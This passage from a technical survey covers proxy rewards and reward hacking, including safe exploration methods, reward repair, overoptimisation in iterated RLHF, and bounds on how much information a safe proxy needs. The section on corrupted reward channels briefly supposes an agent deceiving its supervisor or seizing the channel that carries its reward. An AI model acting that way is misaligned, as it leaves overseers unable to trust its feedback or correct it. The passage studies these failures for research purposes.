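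ℓ(*x*) − *L* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*

for some setting *x* already in the safe set, where *d* is the distance between the two.

Suppose a machine has a dial with 16 settings, its true value changes by at most 4 points per step, and any value below 10 is unsafe. The operator does not know the true values, which are:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
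|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 13 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 |

The operator starts at setting 3, which is known to be safe, and can measure values exactly. Setting 3 is worth 18, which is 8 points above the threshold and enough for two steps in either direction, so settings 1 to 5 are safe. Setting 5 is worth 22, and its margin of 12 points extends the safe set to setting 8. Setting 8 is worth 15, which adds setting 9. Setting 9 is worth 12, and a margin of 2 points is not enough for another step, so the expansion stops. The operator settles on setting 5 and never learns that setting 16 is worth 29.

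No other order of measurements would have crossed the gap. Setting 10 has a value below 10, so a setting *k* steps below it has a value below 10 + 4*k*, and certifying any setting beyond the gap from there would take a higher value. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustics (the interaction of heat and sound), has a similar example with one dial. In its simulation, the safe settings ran from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15, and SafeOpt never reached the best setting, at 14. With several dials, there may be a safe path around the unsafe area.

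Noise shrinks the reachable set. If measurements are accurate only to within 2 points, the expansion ends at setting 8, and setting 9 stays uncertified although it is safe. SafeOpt handles noise with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby settings tend to have similar values. For each setting, the process gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ, and the lower bound is μ − βσ for some factor β. The algorithm measures the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

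Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one whose value is within ε of the best reachable value. They also showed that no algorithm that learns values only to within ε can certify a setting outside the reachable set as safe.

### When the smoothness limit is a guess

The guarantee depends on *L*. If the operator assumed a limit of 2 points per step instead of 4, the measurement at setting 5 would certify settings 10 and 11, which are both unsafe. If the operator assumed a limit of 9, the measurement at the starting setting would certify only that setting.

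The factor β is also hard to choose. Its correct value depends on a norm that measures how irregular the unknown function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot at present bound this norm from what they know about a machine. Most implementations set β to 2 or another constant, which voids the safety guarantee and led to safety violations in simulations. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant whose safety relies only on *L* and a limit on the noise, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics or a good simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that constants remain the usual choice and may still produce usefully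 cautious behaviour. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors and walking robots.

In the thousand-plan example, the smoothness assumption fails. True value rises by 0.1 from each plan to the next until the last step, where it falls by 499.9. Suppose a plan is unsafe if it is worth less than zero. An operator who had measured many plans would naturally assume a limit of 0.1 per plan, and the rule would then certify the flawed top plan. With the correct limit of 499.9, the rule would certify no plans beyond those already measured.

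SafeOpt originally used one quantity as both the objective and the test of safety. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two because a controller that tracks its target closely on average may still overshoot dangerously. Their version, which they used to tune a quadrotor, maximizes a performance score and checks separate safety measurements, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, each against its own threshold. The performance score can then be a proxy, as long as the safety measurements are accurate and cover everything that could go wrong.

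### Backups and advisers

An operator can explore beyond a gap if there is time to rescue a failing trial. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) has a robot first learn from which states a backup controller can still bring it to safety. The robot then tries controllers from anywhere in the search space, and the backup takes over when the robot reaches the edge of these recoverable states. Under assumptions about the robot's dynamics, this finds the best safe controller overall while avoiding failures with high probability. It works only if failures develop gradually and visibly, so it can't prevent a failure caused by a single irreversible step.

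*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies irreversible steps, which it calls traps. Suppose one button gives 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps pressing it, and another leads permanently to a state that gives no points. An agent that does not know which is which cannot safely find out alone. Kosoy therefore adds an adviser who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability.

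The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which cannot lead into a trap as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act and learns from the result.

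As its task gets longer, the agent needs less help relative to the task's length. If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on the number of requests for help grows only about tenfold, and the bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth. But if the number of hypotheses doubles, the horizon must become more than 64 times as long to keep the same bound on the loss.

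The theorem also assumes that the reward function is correct. If the reward is a proxy, the agent will exploit the proxy's errors wherever the adviser's possible actions allow.

### Asking about the outputs that matter

When the proxy itself is in doubt, it is most useful to measure the true value of the plans the optimizer favors. In the thousand-plan example, finding the flawed plan takes 1,000 checks on average when checking random plans from the base distribution, 10 or 11 when checking the outputs of best-of-100, and one when checking an agent that always takes the top plan. These checks are harmless if the plans are only descriptions, but if checking a plan means carrying it out, finding the flaw means accepting an outcome worth −400.

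An engineer can also raise the optimization pressure in steps and, as in the classical ratio test, continue only while the measured true gain stays close to the proxy gain. In the example of the thousand plans, going from best-of-5 to best-of-13 raises the average proxy score by 9.5 points and the average true value by 5.5. Going from 13 to 30 raises the average proxy score by another 3.9 points but lowers the average true value by 4.4. However, a sample of 20 outputs from best-of-30 has a 55% chance of not including the flawed plan, in which case the engineer would wrongly raise the pressure again.

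Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a training method that targets checks in this way, called preference-based reward repair (PBRR). A person writes a proxy reward S, and a neural network learns a correction *g*, so the agent maximizes S + *g*. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
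2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller.
3. Refit *g* to all the comparisons so far.

If people prefer behaviour A but the proxy gives B a higher score, the network could either raise A's score or lower B's. PBRR favours lowering B's by adding two penalties to the usual loss for learning from comparisons:

λ₁ · average of [*g*(A)² + *g*(B)²] over pairs that S ranks correctly,
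λ₂ · average of *g*(preferred behaviour)² over pairs that S ranks wrongly.

The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the proxy was already right, and the λ₂ penalty discourages raising the score of the preferred behaviour. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so with enough data the method can also correct a proxy that underrates good behaviour.

For the thousand plans, one comparison between the top plan and an average plan would reveal the flaw, and lowering the top plan's score would put plan 999, worth 99.9, in first place. If the top hundred plans had unrelated flaws, the repair would take about a hundred comparisons, unless the flawed plans had something in common that the network could learn.

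The paper's regret bound applies to a variant of PBRR that sometimes instead compares the two policies about which the data leave the most uncertainty. If the true reward of a whole course of behaviour is a weighted sum of known features, the bound on the variant's total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound on average regret to about a tenth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this variant, because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable for complex learned rewards.

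They proved a weaker result for the version they did test. If the comparisons contain no errors and cover every relevant pair, a policy that stops changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, the previous round's comparisons would have shown this, and it would no longer rank first under the corrected reward.

The experiments used the tomato grid world and the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators described earlier. After two corrections, PBRR had a higher true reward than every alternative, including the divergence penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, in three of the four environments. In traffic, it matched a method that learns the reward from scratch. It outperformed its reference policy in all four. In glucose regulation, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true reward again, so the repaired reward could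 still be over-optimized. Preferences were also simulated from the true reward, so the results do not show whether people could reliably compare two 5,760-step courses of insulin treatment.

PBRR finds errors by training a policy on the flawed proxy and examining the policy's behaviour, so it leaves the region of validity by design. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real motorway the policy from the first round would block the on-ramp.

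### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

Developers of language models use a similar procedure, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback. In each round, they train a reward model on human comparisons, optimize the language model against it, and collect new comparisons of the updated model's outputs. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama series among the models trained this way.

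*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports experiments on how much four such rounds help. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and compared two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million.

In the first round, true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original model, true reward stayed positive even past that point by the fourth round. The gap between proxy and true reward also narrowed. For most methods, the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and true rewards diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the labelled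 outputs.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels so far. This needs no extra labels, but the reward models train on a total of 10,000 comparisons over four rounds, counting repeats, instead of 4,000. In the fourth round, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first reward model, which was also trained on 1,000. So labels on the current policy's outputs help even when each reward model trains on the same number. With small models, averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one, but with larger models it came close to pooling all the labels.

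Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, so a better reward model does not necessarily correct a policy that has already overoptimized an older one.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) correct the reward during training instead of between rounds. A language model periodically reviews the policy's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviours the reward model seems to reward. A judge applies these penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. Adding the penalties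 allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results. The gains held even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found. But the penalties can only cover faults the reviewing model recognizes.

### When the check itself is wrong

All these methods rely on a check that is right on average. Suppose the people who judge the dial settings overrate setting 9 by 2 points. They score it 14, which is exactly one step above the threshold, and so certify setting 10, which is unsafe. Repeating the measurement does not remove this error. Such errors are most likely near the edge of the region, where the behaviour is least familiar. For example, a person who can tell which of two short programs is better may be unable to do so for two operating-system kernels.

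The agent may also influence the check. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* notes that an agent may deceive its supervisor or take over the channel that carries its reward. The paper models such cases, along with sensor faults and programming errors, as states in which the observed reward differs from the true one. It proves that, without further assumptions, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

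The proof pairs each true reward between 0 and 1 with its reverse, 1 minus the original. With a suitable pattern of corruption, both produce the same observations. For example, suppose a house robot can bake cakes or stand in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. In one world, baking is truly worth 0.8 per step and showering is worth 0. In the reversed world, baking is worth 0.2 and showering 1. A robot that always bakes loses 0.8 per step in the reversed world, and one that always showers loses 0.8 in the original. A robot that splits its time equally loses only half as much, 0.4 per step, in either world, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

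An agent can do badly even if it knows that only a few states have false rewards. The paper constructs cases in which most true rewards are high and agents can move freely between states, but an agent that tries to infer the true reward does as badly as one that treats every observed reward as true. With 400 states, both can lose 0.9975 per step out of a possible 1.

Feedback about a state is more useful when the agent receives it in a different state. The paper calls this *decoupled* feedback. In the shower, the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from the wet sensor. If it can also learn about the shower while in the kitchen, it can detect the false reading. Human demonstrations, stories and careful human evaluations can all provide decoupled feedback.

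Suppose at most *q* states give false reports. The agent can then learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2*q* different states. With *q* = 2, five reports suffice, because at least three are true and therefore agree. But learning this way may take very long. For 100 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, the paper's upper bound on the expected time is about 21 trillion steps.

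A majority vote also fails if most of the reports share an error. Someone who misjudges a kind of behaviour will probably misjudge it wherever the agent is. The paper acknowledges that its assumption suits faulty sensors better than faulty evaluators.

Without decoupled feedback, the agent can still limit the damage by choosing at random among high-reward states. Suppose again that at most four of the 400 states have false rewards and at least 40 are truly worth 0.9 or more. If the agent picks at random among the states that appear to be worth at least 0.9, it gets a false one less than 10% of the time. Its average true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with as little as 0.0025 for the two agents above. But it has to visit every state first, which is acceptable only if no state is a trap.

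### What safe widening requires

Widening the region safely requires a trusted measurement of true value beyond its current edge. A judge who makes the same mistakes as the proxy cannot provide one. The proxy's errors must also change gradually, because otherwise a measurement at one point can't be used to estimate the error at the next. Nobody can be certain how gradually the errors change, so people must be able to survive an occasional mistake.

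Training a language model to write text often meets this last condition, because people can read an output before anyone acts on it. Training an agent that sends emails or runs commands meets the condition only if the agent works in a simulator or someone can stop it or undo its actions.

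## How much information a proxy needs as the optimizer grows more capable

A region of validity usually excludes some policies, however far it is widened. A designer might instead hope for a proxy whose region covers every policy a capable optimizer can reach, with no limit on optimization pressure. Whether such a proxy exists depends on how strict the guarantee has to be.

### Proxies that can never mislead

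The strictest guarantee is that no way of raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if they rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A proxy is unhackable if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives them all the same score. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable proxies over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, unless the true reward is constant.

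This is because a reward is a direction in the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step increases one and decreases the other. In the earlier square example, where the proxy is *x* + 0.5*y* and the true reward is *x* − 0.5*y*, any step straight up raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The proof works for any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently similar ones. The set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic policies both qualify. The result therefore still holds when a designer ignores policies that a good optimizer would never choose.

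Restricting the agent to finitely many policies can make an incomplete proxy unhackable. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1, and never acts at random. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one room it omits can never outweigh a difference in the rooms it counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot may randomize, the first proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then scores 0.5 and is truly worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is truly worth 1.

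Skalse and colleagues also prove that every true reward has a useful unhackable proxy over any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. The proof gradually changes the true reward until some policies tie, so it requires already knowing the true reward.

Hackability does not measure how much true reward can be lost. If the two rewards in the square have length 1 and differ by an angle of only 1°, they are hackable, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can lower the true reward by at most 0.05, out of a range of at least 2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and suggest ignoring reversals smaller than some tolerance.

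*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops such a tolerance for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Even if the reward is exact, errors in the model can reverse the ranking of policies. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth for any state and action, and let rewards run from 0 to 1. If the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

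H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

then no two policies exist such that the model favours one by more than ε and reality favours the other by more than ε. With ε = 1, a δ of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and a δ of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far thus requires a model 100 times as accurate. The standard also becomes stricter in relative terms, because the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible return grows from 11 to 101.

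### Leaving out what competes for resources

Many proxies go wrong because they leave out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person values several attributes and the resources available for them are limited. The proxy rewards only some of those attributes.

In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 3, 6 and 7, for a true value of 18, and none can fall below zero. Maximizing the proxy raises the two counted attributes to 7.07 each and reduces the others to zero, so true value ends at 14.1. Along the way, true value may rise as high as 20,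 if all four attributes equal 5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. They also prove that if, for every level of true value, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set, then true value ends below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

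In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, neither feature can be negative, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Full optimization leads to *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2). The condition holds in both cases, so it does not settle whether optimization does harm. If *y* could fall to −10, true value would end at about −5.7 from either starting point. The condition also excludes every true objective with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can do harm for those objectives too.

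Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. This holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2). Together with the first theorem, it implies that full optimization leaves things worse than doing nothing. Adopting this condition means assuming most of what it is meant to prove, but designers can at least check it against a real case by asking whether they would accept losing all of something the proxy omits in return for as much as possible of what it counts. For a school that measures only test scores, the answer is plainly no.

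These theorems describe the end state of optimization but do not identify when harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeatedly changing the proxy can lead to the best state, if the proxy at each stage covers the attributes that yield the most and the least true value per unit of resources while all others stay fixed. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true value, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

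### The information a safe proxy must carry

If a proxy fails because of what it omits, a designer could try to include more information in it. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum amount that it must contain. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

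Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1. The first is the value of *uninformed action*, the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of *optimizing an unrelated reward*. They expect this value to be near zero, because a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world so thoroughly that little of value remains. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two values.

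Let R be the value of optimizing an unrelated reward plus half the standard deviation of that reward's true outcome. An outcome's *attainability* is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let *p* be the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem assumes that different outcomes have independent true rewards from the same distribution, and that these rewards are unrelated to what is attainable. If optimizing the proxy achieves at least V†, the proxy must then carry at least

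(1/*p*) · [V† log₂(V†/R) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − R))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and R.

With an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a reference value R of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes.

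The proof is easiest to follow in a toy case with the same numbers:

1. Each outcome is safe, with a reward of 1, with probability 1%, and otherwise has a reward of 0. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to a million. A random draw then selects one label, and the agent can attain only the outcomes that have it.
2. The designer writes the proxy before the draw. For each label, the proxy ranks one outcome highest, and the agent will choose that outcome if the draw selects the label.
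3. If the proxy contains no information, its favourite for any label is safe 1% of the time. Raising that probability to *v* takes at least as many bits as the KL divergence between coins with probabilities *v* and 0.01.
4. Information about outcomes with one label reveals nothing about outcomes with another, so the bits for all million labels add up.
5. The agent's expected reward is the average of *v* over the labels. Since KL divergence is convex in *v*, the cheapest way to average 0.5 is to reach 0.5 for every label, at 2.33 bits each.

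Acting without information remains safe in this toy case because Marklund and colleagues assume that a random policy produces a safe outcome more often than picking an outcome at random would.

### When the requirement is prohibitive

A few hundred kilobytes is a lot of information to get from human feedback. A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, so even the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment of Aouad and colleagues would provide at most about an eighth of that. A reward model built on a pretrained language model can also use the information about human preferences in its pretraining text, which may be far more than the comparisons provide.

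The table shows how the minimum changes with the assumptions.

| Highest attainability *p* | Reference value R | Threshold V† | Information at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.7 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.5 | 291 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.9 | 689 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 0.5 | 291 megabytes |
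| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 291 terabytes |

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the minimum. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain raises it a thousandfold, while making R ten thousand times smaller raises it less than fourfold.

More power over the world does not by itself increase the amount of information a proxy needs. If an agent could bring about any outcome, *p* would be 1, and the designer would only have to identify one safe target. The proxy needs a lot of information when the designer can't foresee which targets the agent will be able to reach. In this model, the agent is dangerous because it finds the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, however strange that outcome is.

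Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information a proxy needs is impractically large for a coding agent that runs a company's software. In this example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. Since each record is very unlikely to be attainable, the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them, and so contain millions or billions of terabytes.

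This estimate is hard to reconcile with the formula, which counts the bits needed to find a safe outcome rather than to describe one in full. If one record in a hundred is safe, finding one takes only 6.6 bits. For the bracket to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, R would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. R could be that small if outcomes were arbitrary strings of data, because nearly all of them would be gibberish. But then a short rule requiring each string to look like a log would exclude most of the bad outcomes, which is impossible if every outcome has an independent reward.

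### Outcomes that resemble each other

Real preferences are far from independent across outcomes, since someone who wants to avoid one blackout wants to avoid others like it. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, which they call cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the highest attainability of any cell.

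They expect this to help little. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome. The result is very different if each outcome's attainability is independent of the others'. Suppose a cell contains a million such outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%. If this is true of every cell, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits.

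Which assumption fits better depends on the task. There are many ways to get through a night without a blackout, and if a failed transformer rules out one, others usually remain. A drug that works only if one particular protein causes the disease is closer to the case Marklund and colleagues describe, because a single unknown fact can make all similar outcomes unattainable together. The theorem proves that a safe proxy can require an enormous amount of information, but not that any real task has the attainabilities that would make this so.

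### Learning preferences after the environment

The bound also assumes that the designer provides all the information before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants. The designer can comment on its behaviour, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment may contain clues.

In the toy case, this would remove nearly all of the information needed. Once the draw has selected a label, the other 999,999 no longer matter, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33. If the agent described attainable outcomes one at a time and asked whether each was safe, it would find a safe one after 100 questions on average. This requires an agent that asks before it acts and a designer who can judge the descriptions correctly. The previous section showed that judging them is often the hard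 part. Marklund and colleagues do not prove that continued learning prevents catastrophe, and they leave the conditions under which it would to future work.

### Some pressure can beat none

A proxy with too little information for full optimization may still be useful under weaker optimization. Marklund and colleagues start from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and multiply each policy's probability by exp(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimization pressure. They prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit does better than uninformed action when optimized at some λ above zero. The only other condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value once the environment and true reward are known.

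The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple *k* of the true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the expected true value initially increases at a rate of *k* times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure helps, but the gain may be tiny. If *k* is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, the initial rate is 0.001 per unit of λ.

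The theorem does not apply to every proxy, since optimizing one that ranks the starting policies backwards would do harm from the first step. It also does not provide a way to find a good λ. Finding the turning point still requires measurements of true value, or assumptions like those behind the stopping rules described earlier.

### Harmless and disastrous failures

A robot that knocks over a vase and one that destroys a city both do worse than no robot at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, provide a scale for such failures. The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected true value if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected true value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and follows the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance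 V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V₀.

In the grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state that people have already created, and the rest comes from improvements they would go on to make. An agent that achieves 7.4 has undone 5% of the 7.8, and one that achieves 2 has undone 74%.

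Marklund and colleagues' larger example is a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or empty air, but hardly one with a city in it, so the orthogonal value reflects the loss of everything the players have built. The worst possible case for a designer who is afraid of spiders might instead be a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. An agent with a badly specified goal has no particular reason to build that, which is why Marklund and colleagues do not measure catastrophe against the worst case.

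Failures that are equivalent under the earlier theorems can differ on this scale. Suppose each final state lasts forever and a state in which every attribute is zero has the orthogonal value. The recommendation system's fall from 18 to 14.1 then undoes 21% of the benefit, while the fall from 6 to −5.7 in Neth's example undoes more than the entire benefit.

Marklund and colleagues previously used the value of optimizing an unrelated reward as their reference value. They now consider this problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. This problem does not affect the information bound under the bound's assumptions. If the rewards of all outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, any outcome chosen without regard to the true reward has the same expected value, whether an optimizer or a short program chose it.

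The definition uses expected values, so it does not distinguish a frequent small loss from a rare disaster. An agent that always undoes 5% of the benefit gets the same rating as one that undoes all of it 5% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.
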